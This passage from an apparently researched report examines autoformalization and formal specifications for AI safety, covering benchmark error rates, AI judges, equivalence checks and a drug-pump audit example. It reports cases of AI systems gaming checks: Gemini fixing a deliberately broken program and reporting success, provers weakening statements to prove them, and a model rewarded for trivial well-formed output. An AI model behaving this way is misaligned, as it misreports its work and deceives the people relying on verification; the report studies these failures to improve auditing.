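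Dickson made a more careful argument about the effort required. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought the earlier steps of modelling and specification were harder, and he expected major help with those to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all. His view of which part is harder has held up well. Tegmark (2025), in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate for automatically verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write verified programs succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The Riemann Hypothesis followed a year later. All these systems started from a formal statement, so their success doesn't show that specifications have become easier to write.

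Dickson's forecast looks too pessimistic, since AI systems already write usable specifications for many small programs. But small programs mostly use concepts that already have formal definitions. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that in a field without a formal library, the main work is building the missing theory. Nobody has built a library of definitions for harm or misuse comparable to Mathlib, so anyone writing a broad safety specification would have to do that work too.

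### Compared with no guarantee

Omohundro repeats the claim from his paper with Tegmark that only provable safety is reliable against powerful AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, then cite the dangers of advanced general-purpose AI to show that it is necessary. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann tries to connect them by arguing that verified software in power grids and water systems would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, even if nobody proves anything about that system.

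Max von Hippel gives a more modest defence in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. He co-founded a company that works on autoformalization, and he proposes that AI systems prove their work correct before anyone uses it. He says this would solve some safety problems but not others. For example, it would not stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon.

Ammann also points out that other approaches have their own specification gap. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers train a model on written principles, and it isn't clear how the text translates into behaviour. A formal specification at least has a definite meaning that outsiders can dispute. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers those approaches because of the gap, but it doesn't show that a particular specification is right. A proof can also do harm if it persuades people to drop other safeguards.

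### What misformalized mathematics adds

The mathematical record best supports the commenter who doubted the bridge rules. The commenter's argument was a thought experiment about a malicious designer, but the loopholes that provers found in formalized Erdős problems show that a system can do something similar without malice, by searching for an easy solution.

Omohundro wrote under Dickson's post that he expected AI systems to translate textbooks, manuals and design documents into formal models, until formal versions of all scientific and engineering knowledge existed. The error rates described earlier make that look optimistic, since they come from mathematics, which has an excellent formal library. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns against using its own system's output in safety-critical applications or safety cases without independent review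 by a qualified expert, even when the output has passed the system's checks.

Autoformalization is also central to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026), a post by verification specialists who still favour formal methods for AI security. They describe asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program they had deliberately broken. Gemini repaired the program, tested the repaired version and reported success. Similarly, a prover could simplify a program that was too complicated to verify, and the proof would then be about the simpler program. The specialists also warn that a proof about a translated program may assume that the program finishes, which could make the proof nearly worthless. They propose better methods for drawing specifications out of people and validating them.

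Formal mathematics has almost no bearing on the world model. Dickson's claim about the physical world and Ammann's reply about cautious models would be unaffected even if every theorem in Mathlib were perfectly stated.

Ammann's defence of explicit specifications gains some support from DeepMind's collection, whose maintainers could repair its errors because the statements were public and had definite meanings. But miniF2F was also public, and errors survived in it for years, so publication helps only if somebody reads the statements carefully. The record also supports her case for narrow domains, where a specification can use concepts that people have already defined and tested.

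The support for her appeal to conservative design is more qualified. To be cautious, designers have to err in opposite directions, including too many possibilities in the world model and permitting too few behaviours in the specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an exact definition for the specification. A specification is sound if A ⊆ I and complete if I ⊆ A, where A is the set of behaviours that the formal specification admits and I is the set that the user intends. The sufficient specifications described earlier need only be sound. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) uses the same asymmetry and requires a certificate only in the direction that a specification's role demands. No program can fully check either inclusion, because only the user knows what is in I.

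Making a specification stricter also doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a set of Lean specifications for programs and sorted the faults in 80 problems. Features of the Lean language caused trouble in 48 of them, including one where the order in which Lean groups logical symbols made a condition vacuous. Another 10 had constraints that were too strict or too loose, 4 lacked clauses for unusual inputs, and 21 had specifications based on a wrong interpretation of the problem, though a few problems seem to fall into more than one category. A designer can tighten a loose constraint, but a specification based on a wrong interpretation may forbid what the user wanted and permit what the user didn't. Tightening it may only remove more of the behaviour the user wanted.

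## Do AI translators make the gap worse?

The formal models that Omohundro expected AI systems to produce would be reliable only if the translations were faithful, but developers can't train for faithfulness directly. A computer can check whether a translation compiles, whether a prover can prove it and whether it matches a reference version, but a translation can pass any of these checks and still have the wrong meaning.

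### How developers build an autoformalizer

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, describe the whole process for an autoformalizer that beat earlier systems on two benchmarks. They began with 896,000 mathematics problems in ordinary language and kept 256,000. They dropped geometry and combinatorics, which AI systems still found hard to formalize, and turned calculation problems into theorems by adding the answer. They then went through five steps, each of which affects meaning differently:

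1. The existing Kimina autoformalizer wrote 16 Lean versions of each problem, about four million in total. Any misreading that Kimina tends to make enters the data here.
2. Lean discarded the versions that were not well-formed. The maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped would pass.
3. A program grouped the versions that Lean could prove equivalent and picked one from the largest group. Voting like this raised Kimina's score on one benchmark from 35.1% to 45.9%, but a misreading that most of the 16 versions share wins the vote.
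4. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, removed statements that it considered trivial, contradictory or irrelevant. This cut about 254,000 statements to 183,000 and helps against vacuous translations, as far as the model can recognise them.
5. Wu and colleagues trained a general reasoning model on the results and on about 5,800 pairs that people had written or reviewed. In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward only if Lean could prove its statement equivalent to the reference.

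The final reward is the closest of these signals to faithfulness, but the references can be wrong. Some come from miniF2F and ProofNet, and *ReForm* (2025) reports semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. If those rates hold for the copies Wu and colleagues used, about 220 references are wrong. On those problems, the model gets a reward for reproducing the error and none for a faithful translation.

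*FormaRL* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for well-formed Lean, with no check on meaning, soon learns to answer every problem with the same simple, irrelevant statement.

### What the errors look like

Two Lean experts read 100 machine-written statements for Wu and colleagues and identified six common types of error. Three occur when the model misreads the problem before translating it, and the other three occur when it expresses the problem in Lean.

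| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the problem | Taking the price of a dozen for the price of one |
| Wrong or missing mathematical object | Leaving out the constant in an indefinite integral |
| Wrong or missing condition or conclusion | Dropping the equality case of an inequality |
| Wrong Lean term | Using Mathlib's partition of subgroups for an exact covering, as in Problem 274 |
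| Wrong logical structure | Stating one direction of an "if and only if" |
| Wrong or undeclared type | Not declaring that a price is a real number |

One competition problem combines the first and last types. Victoria needs at least 550 doughnuts, which are sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, so she buys 46 dozen for $344.54. Kimina's translation treated $7.49 as the price of a single doughnut. It also did not declare the cost to be a real number, so Lean rejected it. Adding that declaration would make it compile, but the statement would be false, since 552 doughnuts at $7.49 each cost $4,134.48.

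### Repairing a claim until it compiles

When a translation doesn't compile, many systems send it back to the AI model with Lean's error message, and the model tries again. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports how this affected meaning in a tool that checks university students' linear algebra proofs. The tool splits a proof into steps, translates each into Lean, tries to prove it, and translates the Lean back into English so that students can see how it interpreted each step.

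Experts examined every step from 23 study sessions and judged the tool's handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 of those 22 cases, the tool had corrected a student's small slip, such as an omitted transpose.

Suppose a matrix A has three rows and two columns, and a student writes AA instead of AᵀA. The product AA is undefined, and Lean's matrix types include the dimensions, so no well-formed Lean statement can express the student's claim. The only faithful response is to report that the step can't be translated. The model was instructed to preserve students' mistakes, but the loop kept prompting it for something that compiled. AᵀA and AAᵀ both compile, but they are different matrices, so a repair can also produce the wrong one.

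The other main cause was vague writing, which the tool sometimes turned into a stronger claim than the student had made.

The tool showed students its interpretation, so they often noticed the change, and in 11 revisions noticing it led them to discover their own mistake. In three cases they missed it. Students usually looked first at the steps with error messages, and the tool had marked the altered step as verified. Guo and colleagues expect stronger AI models to reduce unfaithful translation only slightly.

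Engineers also make mistakes in requirements documents. If a translator silently repairs one, they lose a chance to learn that the document was inconsistent. AI translators already repair specifications for software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes one that converted specifications from one verification language to another and used the verifier's feedback to repair each one.

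### Keeping what a prover can prove

Wu and colleagues also compared autoformalizers by how many of their statements a prover could prove. From 10,000 problems, the prover proved 4,940 of their system's statements and 4,549 of Kimina's. The researchers present this as a sign of quality. False statements lower the score, but an autoformalizer that dropped the difficult half of each conclusion would score even better.

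They then trained a new prover on the proved statements, about 120,000 in one experiment. By the same arithmetic as for solved open problems, keeping only proved statements favours weak ones over faithful ones that are harder to prove.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* shows the same bias in software. Three AI systems wrote programs to meet the specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean programming problems, and tried to prove the programs correct. Many of the specifications were flawed, but the proof attempts exposed only about half of the flaws. Each system also proved between 24 and 34 programs correct against a flawed specification, and did so more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

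Training can reinforce this bias. *GAR* (2025) describes a prover that could revise its own answers and began to simplify the statements it was supposed to prove. By the fourth training step, it had altered 74% of them at least once. With a penalty for altering statements, the rate stayed below 40%. Some of the alterations may have been harmless rewording. The comparator tool can catch such changes by a prover, but an autoformalizer writes the statement itself, so there is no fixed version to compare it with.

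In software, the emptiest specifications are `ensures true`, which every result satisfies, and `requires false`, which allows no inputs. *SpecRL* (2026) notes that such a specification can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one whose proof fails, so its training method gives both forms zero reward. A rule like this probably wouldn't catch a subtler weakness, such as the one in the ladder specification.

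### Changing the wording

A faithful translator should produce equivalent statements from two sentences with the same meaning. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested this with two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On ProofNet, 37% of Claude's first translations compiled when it worked from the original English, and 47% when it worked from paraphrases Claude wrote. The same change lowered GPT-4o-mini's share from 10% to 7%.

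These results show that wording matters, but they don't measure faithfulness. Moore and Shah checked whether each translation compiled and scored it by how many word sequences it shared with a reference. Swapping "for every" and "there exists" changes few words, so a badly wrong translation can score well. The models also wrote the paraphrases from the formal statements, which may explain why the paraphrases were often easier to translate than the original English.

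*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) reworded sentences by fixed rules instead, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and tested newer models including GPT-5.4. It reports that the original and reworded sentences led to provably equivalent statements in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Most disagreements arose because at least one translation didn't compile. When both compiled, they nearly always meant the same thing.

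The 19% to 56% range is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues count translations that don't compile as disagreements, so the agreement rate can't exceed the share of pairs in which both translations compile. But they report agreement of at least 44% on miniF2F, where both translations compiled in at most 21% of pairs. Perhaps they counted identical translations as agreeing even when neither compiled. Their finding about the pairs that did compile doesn't depend on this, although on ProofNet it is based on only 21 to 34 pairs per model.

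*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests translations of whole proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of miniF2F fully correctly, depending on the style of the English.

On this evidence, rewording a claim mostly affects whether its translation compiles, not what the translation means. A translation that fails to compile misleads nobody by itself. But if the system then repairs it, a harmless change of wording may have sent a correct claim into the repair loop that altered the students' proofs.

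### More translations than people can read

Wu and colleagues kept 183,000 statements after filtering. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. The only human review they report is an expert analysis of 100 statements.

Even if only 1.7% of the 183,000 statements were unfaithful, the rate for correct steps in the LeanSide study, more than 3,000 would be bad. Reading a random sample would give a good estimate of that number but wouldn't identify all the bad statements. This may be tolerable in training data, where no single statement matters much. An engineer using a library of formal models for safety cases would rely on particular statements and need to know whether those were right.

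### One misunderstanding in several documents

The doughnut error is easy to find because the problem came with an answer. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to write an ordering program, a specification and some tests, and the system again takes $7.49 as the price of one doughnut. The program charges $4,134.48 for 46 dozen, and every check passes because the specification and tests both require that amount.

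If three people each independently misread 10% of requirements, all three would misread the same requirement at most one time in 1,000. A single AI system with the same error rate that carries its reading from one document to the next could get a requirement wrong in all three documents up to 10% of the time.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured how often this kind of failure is possible. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. An AI model reads a requirement, writes a specification, and writes a program that a verifier checks against that specification. The model succeeds only if the verifier accepts the program and the specification covers every obligation on a list that the researchers wrote by hand and the model never sees. A specification gets no credit for an input condition that is stricter than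 required, so writing `requires false` doesn't help.

Across four models and four languages, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only about 44% were full successes. So nearly four in ten verified programs had a specification that failed to cover some obligation. The true share may be lower, because the automatic scoring also gives no credit for clauses it can't interpret. These programs may still have behaved correctly, as IronFleet's servers did. The figure is therefore only an upper bound on how often a shared misunderstanding passed verification.

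Two of the results show why better proving doesn't help much here:

- DeepSeek V3.2 wrote C programs and then repaired them using the verifier's error messages. This raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but full successes rose only from 8 to 11.
- Kimi K2.7 Code listed the requirements explicitly and reviewed its own specifications before writing Rust. Its average coverage of the obligations rose from 70% to 76%, but verified programs fell from 91 to 60 and full successes from 57 to 43.

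Qian and colleagues suggest that the fuller specifications were harder to meet. If so, a developer who measures progress by the number of verified programs has a reason to prefer incomplete specifications. Claude Sonnet 5, using both methods, had the highest overall success rate at 65.5%, with 85 successes out of 100 in Python but only 31 in C.

### People and AI systems on the same problems

Newer systems translate better. On ProverBench, Wu and colleagues' system matched the reference on the first attempt for 26.7% of problems, against 13.3% for Kimina. Both figures are probably too low, because the scoring program runs only a simple search for a proof of equivalence. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) gives the same warning about its scores for AI-written specifications on CLEVER and VERINA (a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks), where a zero for equivalence means only that nobody found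 a proof.

CLEVER shows how much the result depends on the standard. The original evaluation, which allowed ten minutes per problem, completed 1 of the 161 problems from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports these results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting a success in any of several runs:

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| The specification is provably equivalent to the human-written one | 67 of 161 |
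| The specification is an acceptable reading of the problem | 159 of 161 |
| As in the first row, with a program proved correct against the human-written specification | 59 of 161 |
| As in the second row, with a program proved correct against Claude's own specification | 151 of 157 |

(The last row leaves out four problems with faults elsewhere in the benchmark.)

The first and second rows differ so much mainly because 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were flawed. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had more than one reasonable reading. In a single attempt with minimal instructions, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 91% of the problems, GPT-5.4 for 84% and Kimi K2.5 for 75%, while the human-written specifications were sound for about half.

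Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing people and AI systems on the same task, and it favours the AI systems. But people confirmed the faults in the human-written specifications, whereas each AI system judged its own specifications and might have repeated any misreading it made when writing them. The researchers did inspect Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable. The problems are also short and well known, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

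Humans and Claude made different mistakes. Most of the human errors came from the Lean language, and in 15 problems the author had written "P and Q" for "if P then Q". For example, "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element" is impossible to satisfy for an empty list, so an attempt to prove a program correct will expose the error. Claude made fewer errors, but most were missing constraints, which a proof is less likely to expose. More detailed instructions cut them from 10 to 2 per run, but they returned when the researchers asked Claude for several alternative readings of each problem.

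## Can AI make specifications easier to audit?

AI systems write formal statements faster than people can read them, but AI might also speed up the reading. Researchers have built tools that look for defects in a formal statement, translate it back into English or compare it with another version, and have measured the accuracy of most of these tools.

### Defects that a program can prove

One of the checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran over five benchmarks searches for counterexamples by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. For example, one problem asks when P = t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t from 1 to 6. The answer is t = 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version makes t a natural number, so Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and P as 180. Trying t = 2 therefore refutes the Lean statement.

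Another checker tries to prove that a statement's conditions contradict each other. The remaining checkers mostly issue warnings, for example when Lean can't rule out a division by zero.

A counterexample proves that the statement is false, and a contradiction proves that it is vacuous. A warning doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because Lean's automatic tactics find only about 60% of the safeguards that are present. The counterexample search can also use `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark designers to forbid or restrict this command, since compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.

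Ammanamanchi and colleagues also used AI models to filter out the false warnings. GPT-5.2 cut ProverBench's warnings from 427 to 277, and they report that it kept every known error. That is hard to reconcile with its results on the 55 warnings they had labelled by hand, where it dismissed 7 of the 42 real ones.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that drops one condition at a time from a theorem. For example, a function called `clamp` moves a number x into the range from lo to hi, and a theorem says that the result never exceeds hi, provided that lo ≤ hi. Without that condition, the tool finds the counterexample lo = 1, hi = 0, x = 1, where the result, 1, exceeds hi, so the condition is needed. A companion theorem says that the result is never below lo. Its original proof still works without the condition, which shows the reviewer that the condition is unnecessary there.

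Che and colleagues tried these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or not. The checks flagged 47 statements by finding counterexamples or contradictions, and only two of those had been labelled faithful. Both are false at n = 0, so the labels may be wrong. But the checks found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, or 8% if unnecessary conditions count. Most of the others were "true, consistent and about the wrong thing", like the maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped. A statement with a 14% chance of being unfaithful still has about a 13% chance after passing these checks.

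### AI models as judges

Recognising that a Lean statement is about the wrong thing requires comparing it with the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether AI models can do this on 92 problems with known errors. They asked six yes-or-no questions about each problem, one for each type of error.

GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. Its overall accuracy was 54.6%. Together, these figures imply that about 85 of the 552 answers should have been "yes". GPT-5.2 found about 77 of these errors and raised about 245 false alarms. (The scoring counted a real error reported under the wrong type as a false alarm, so the judge was probably somewhat more useful than its precision suggests.)

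The table shows how the two best-documented judges did on each type of error. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and it is low if either is low.

| Type of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematical definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Missing or extra conditions | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantifiers or numbering | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong kind of number or object | 0.33 | 0.27 |
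| Wrong logical structure or goal | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Fault in the English problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Even a recall of 0.91 leaves a lot of risk in a long specification. If ten clauses are flawed and the judge's misses are independent of one another, the chance that it catches all ten flaws is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. Adding a second judge with the same recall would raise this to about 92%, but only if its misses were independent of the first judge's.

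The judge's independence is doubtful when it and the translator are similar models, because the judge may share the translator's misreading, as with the price of the doughnuts. GPT-5.2's recall of 0.91 was measured on statements from existing benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the model would catch its own mistakes. None of the studies here measured how often a translator and a judge share an error.

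Che and colleagues used a later model, Qwen3.5-122B, as a judge, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful statements. Its warnings were right about 90% of the time on textbook exercises but only 51% of the time on graduate-level statements. The warnings were more likely to be right because about 60% of the whole sample was unfaithful. If the judge kept the same error rates on a collection where 14% of statements were unfaithful, only about 40% of its warnings would be right.

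Researchers now use newer judges than GPT-5.2, and these may well do better. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), for example, used GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash to assess 225 formal templates independently. But a judge's measured accuracy can go out of date. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that judges trained on the output of older translators lose accuracy on the output of newer ones.

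### Translating the statement back into English

Many people who could judge a specification can't read Lean. An AI model can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a person can compare the result with the original sentence. The model should not see the original, because it might repeat it.

Some of the differences that matter can be lost when a formal statement is translated into English. The false version of the maximum theorem, without the non-empty condition, translates naturally as "a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which most readers would approve. A model can also make the same mistake when it formalizes a statement and when it translates the result back. If it wrongly believes that Mathlib's partition of subgroups means an exact covering, as in Problem 274, it will use the term to formalize an exact covering and then translate the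 term back as "exact covering".

*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes using fixed rules to translate formal statements back into ordinary language, because AI models can invent things that aren't in the code. The rules could state every convention, for example by writing "subtraction that stops at 0" wherever Lean uses it. The reader still has to compare the translation with the original informal statement, since ordinary language has no formal definition that a program could use to do so.

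Some systems automate the comparison too. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* describes one that translates the English version back into formal language and tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, an AI judge looks for the step that went wrong. In this system, agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a translation to count as faithful. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip doesn't always mean the first translation was correct.

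Ospanov and colleagues compared an automated check of this kind with Lean experts. The check translated each statement back into English, and a second model compared the result with the original problem. Here are the shares of miniF2F test problems for which each accepted a translation:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Automated check | Lean experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
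| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The automated check was stricter than the experts with one attempt but more lenient with 128. Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 2% of bad translations, and a translator submits 128 bad ones, the judge accepts at least one about 92% of the time. The table exaggerates the effect, because the experts read only the first translation that compiled, which may not be the one the judge accepted. But the same problem can arise whenever a developer lets a translator retry until a judge approves.

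### Proving that two statements agree

If people already have a formal statement they trust, a program can check whether a new one makes the same claim. Proving that each implies the other isn't enough, because any two proved theorems imply each other, even "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational".

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, therefore restrict what a proof of equivalence may do. It has to turn one statement into the other by a chain of small steps, and there are four kinds:

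- rearranging the logic without changing its parts
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library
- changing variables, for example by putting a particular value in place of a variable
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of its conclusion.

The last two can lose information, so a second chain must go in the opposite direction. The program reads the finished proof that Lean checks to see which steps it contains and whether it uses the other statement.

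Li and colleagues tested a simple search for such chains on 1,303 pairs of statements. It found 242 of the equivalent pairs (65.6%) and accepted no others. An earlier tool, BEq+, found 61.8% and wrongly accepted ten pairs. These figures depend on 102 labels that the team changed, mostly after their own tools had failed to certify the pairs. Under the original labels, their search found only 51.4% of the equivalent pairs, though it still accepted no others.

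They then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs, but the program that audits the proofs rejected all of these. Under the best prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol certified 81% of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 65% for the simple search. Because the rules for accepting a proof are fixed, a stronger prover can find more valid proofs without making the test easier to pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriting step could in principle connect unrelated theorems, so acceptance is strong evidence that two statements mean the same thing but does not prove it.

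A certificate of this kind shows only that the new statement agrees with the reference. A statement that copies a mistake in the reference will pass, and about half of the human-written references in the CLEVER benchmark were flawed. A rejection doesn't show that the statements differ, either. *Fyan* (2026) reports that BEq+ accepted a reference compared with itself but could reject a copy that differed only in the name of a newly defined structure. This is a bigger problem for safety specifications, which will need many new definitions, than for textbook mathematics.

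People may also disagree about what counts as the same claim. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) gives the example of two versions of the claim that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n, one covering the natural numbers and the other all the integers. Whether the difference matters depends on what the author wanted.

When no reference formalization exists, an auditor can compare two independent translations. If a program can prove that one implies the other but not the reverse, that suggests which version is stronger and where to look for a missing condition. If both translators misread the sentence in the same way, their versions will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

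### Testing what follows from a statement

The method in *The Faithfulness Gap* also works without a formal reference. An AI model reads the English claim, writes small test statements called probes, and predicts whether each should follow from the claim. To help the model find useful probes, a program alters the claim in a known way, for example by swapping its quantifiers, and the model looks for probes that would distinguish the altered claim from the original. An autoformalizer translates the probes into Lean, which has 30 seconds per probe to test the prediction on the formal statement. The score depends on how many predictions hold.

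Mohammad and Sheikh report that this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an AI judge caught 63.3% and back-translation 58.9%. A program introduced the errors in this test, and they were of the four kinds the probes target, which favours the method. On 384 machine-written translations, the method's verdicts agreed with the experts' almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

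The paper's title refers to "certifying" equivalence, but Lean certifies only the individual implications. An AI model supplies the predictions and the Lean versions of the probes, and either can be wrong. The probes also missed an error in one of the paper's examples. The original claim was that a group homomorphism (a map that respects the group's operation) never sends two elements to the same place if it sends only the identity to the identity. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, where elements need not have inverses, and the probes rated it faithful. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this change, which a separate check of the types flagged, as a difference in convention, but the monoid version is false. For example, the words in the letters a and b form a monoid under joining, and the map from each word to its length is a homomorphism. Only the empty word has length 0, but "a" and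 "b" both have length 1.

The method also depends on the time limit to distinguish the swapped maximum theorem from the faithful one. A faster prover would make the two harder to tell apart but would improve Li and colleagues' test.

Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that one probe aimed at an error in the type of a number or object exposes it 31% of the time. If probes failed independently, eight of them would miss only about 5% of such errors, but the method missed 34%. Its scoring threshold and time limit may explain part of the difference, but errors that get past one probe probably also tend to get past the others.

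### What an auditor gains

An auditor gains most from results that are easy to confirm. Anyone can check that t = 2 refutes the statement about P without trusting the program that found it. A judge's warning takes more work to confirm, because a person has to decide whether it is right. In the 92-problem test, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to about 320 of the 552 questions. A reviewer who checked only those would save about 40% of the work and miss about 9% of the errors.

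Warnings would be more useful if they pointed to a particular phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) observes that current filters usually accept or reject a whole statement without identifying the unfaithful part. Its benchmark links passages of ordinary language to the matching Lean code, labels each link, and marks content that the translation left out.

Software can also track what people have approved. Suppose someone changes `clamp` so that it returns a different number when lo is greater than hi. The theorems about it keep the same wording and their proofs still work, but a reviewer approved them with the old definition in mind. Che and colleagues' tool stores each approval with a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition it depends on, and it flags the statement for a new review if the statement or any of those definitions changes.

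Che and colleagues simulated approvals of 12,898 theorems across 229 revisions of Mathlib files, and the tool sent 118 back for review. Comparing only the text of each theorem would have missed 78 of these and sent back 54 others unnecessarily. The tool's perfect score means little, because the researchers used the tool's definition of a change to decide which reviews were needed.

### Errors in the original sentence

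A formal version can expose some mistakes in the ordinary-language claim. One problem is to find quadratics ax² + bx + c that have positive whole-number coefficients and equal 17 at two different primes, p and q. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = −a(p + q), which is negative, so no such quadratic exists. If the translation is faithful, a prover can show that the conditions contradict each other.

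None of these checks would catch a requirement that is consistent and achievable but wrong. The earlier rule for screening DNA orders counts only direct effects on the human body. A faithful formal version of it has no contradictory conditions, translates back into the same sentence and agrees with a second independent translation, but it still approves the wheat virus.

An AI model can suggest harms that the sentence leaves out, and a model asked about DNA orders might well mention crops. But adding a harm changes the requirement, so people have to decide whether to make that change. A judge that compares a translation with its source can't decide this, because people disagree about the source itself. Mathematics is easier in this respect because a prover can often refute a false claim, but even there GPT-5.2 scored only 0.10 at spotting faults in the English problem statement.

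## What would auditing a safety specification involve?

Each of these checking methods finds different faults, so an auditor would need to use several on the same specification. A small made-up example shows what each one catches. Suppose a hospital wants a drug pump that "must never deliver more than 10 units in any hour".

### One sentence, three formulas

The pump records the time and amount of every delivery. Let D(a, b) be the total in the record from minute a up to, but not including, minute b, counting from midnight. Here is a naive translation:

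Version A: for every whole number k ≥ 0, D(60k, 60k + 60) ≤ 10

This limits the total delivered in each clock hour. A pump that delivers 10 units at 0:59 and 10 more at 1:01 satisfies it, because the deliveries fall in different clock hours. The patient still receives 20 units in two minutes. That is the most the patient can receive in any 60 minutes, since 60 minutes overlap at most two clock hours.

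The repaired version covers every 60-minute window, whenever it starts:

Version B: for every time t, D(t, t + 60) ≤ 10

The window that starts at 0:59 contains both deliveries, so version B rejects this record.

Suppose the hospital wants the rule to apply only while the pump's flow sensor is reliable, and two people each add a condition. One requires the pump to check its sensor at least once every 30 minutes. The other knows that checks interrupt treatment and requires at least 45 minutes between checks.

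Version C: if both conditions hold all day, then D(t, t + 60) ≤ 10 for every t

The conditions can't both hold all day, so version C is vacuous. A pump that delivers 1,000 units at once satisfies it.

A pump that delivers nothing satisfies all three versions. This isn't a misformalization, because the hospital's sentence only forbids delivering too much. But the patient presumably needs the drug, so somebody has to add a requirement such as "deliver every ordered dose unless the limit forbids it". Without the "unless", an order for 12 units in one hour would make the two requirements contradict each other.

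### Five audit methods

An auditor could begin with traces, which here are invented delivery records. Someone who knows the treatment marks each one as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the formula. Versions A and B correctly reject 11 units at once and accept 5 units at 0:10 followed by 5 at 0:50. They differ only on records that straddle the hour, so the auditor has to think of trying one. Version C wrongly accepts every unacceptable record.

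Some records are hard to mark because the sentence is ambiguous. If the pump delivers 10 units at 0:00 and 10 more at exactly 1:00, version B accepts the record because its windows exclude their last instant, but it would reject the record if they included it. A pharmacist should decide whether the windows include that instant.

A witness is a record that meets all of a rule's conditions. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, would show that version C has no witness. It would quickly find one for version A, which has a different fault. For version B, it might return a day with no deliveries, which could lead the auditor to notice that nothing requires the pump to work.

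The auditor can also write down consequences that should follow from the specification and try to derive them with a prover. "Two deliveries less than an hour apart total at most 10 units" follows from version B but not from version A. Under version C's conditions, a prover can derive any statement, including that the pump never delivers more than 1 unit. No version implies that a patient ever receives an ordered dose.

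For a second formalization, a different person or AI model translates the sentence without seeing the first formula. Suppose the result is:

Version D: at each delivery, the total over the preceding 60 minutes, including that delivery, is at most 10

Versions B and D look equivalent, and a proof is short. To show that B implies D, take a delivery at time s, and let r be the time of the earliest delivery that version D counts with it. The window starting at r contains all of those deliveries, so version B limits their total to 10. Conversely, take any window and let s be the time of its last delivery. Every delivery in the window falls within the 60 minutes up to s, so version D limits their total to 10.

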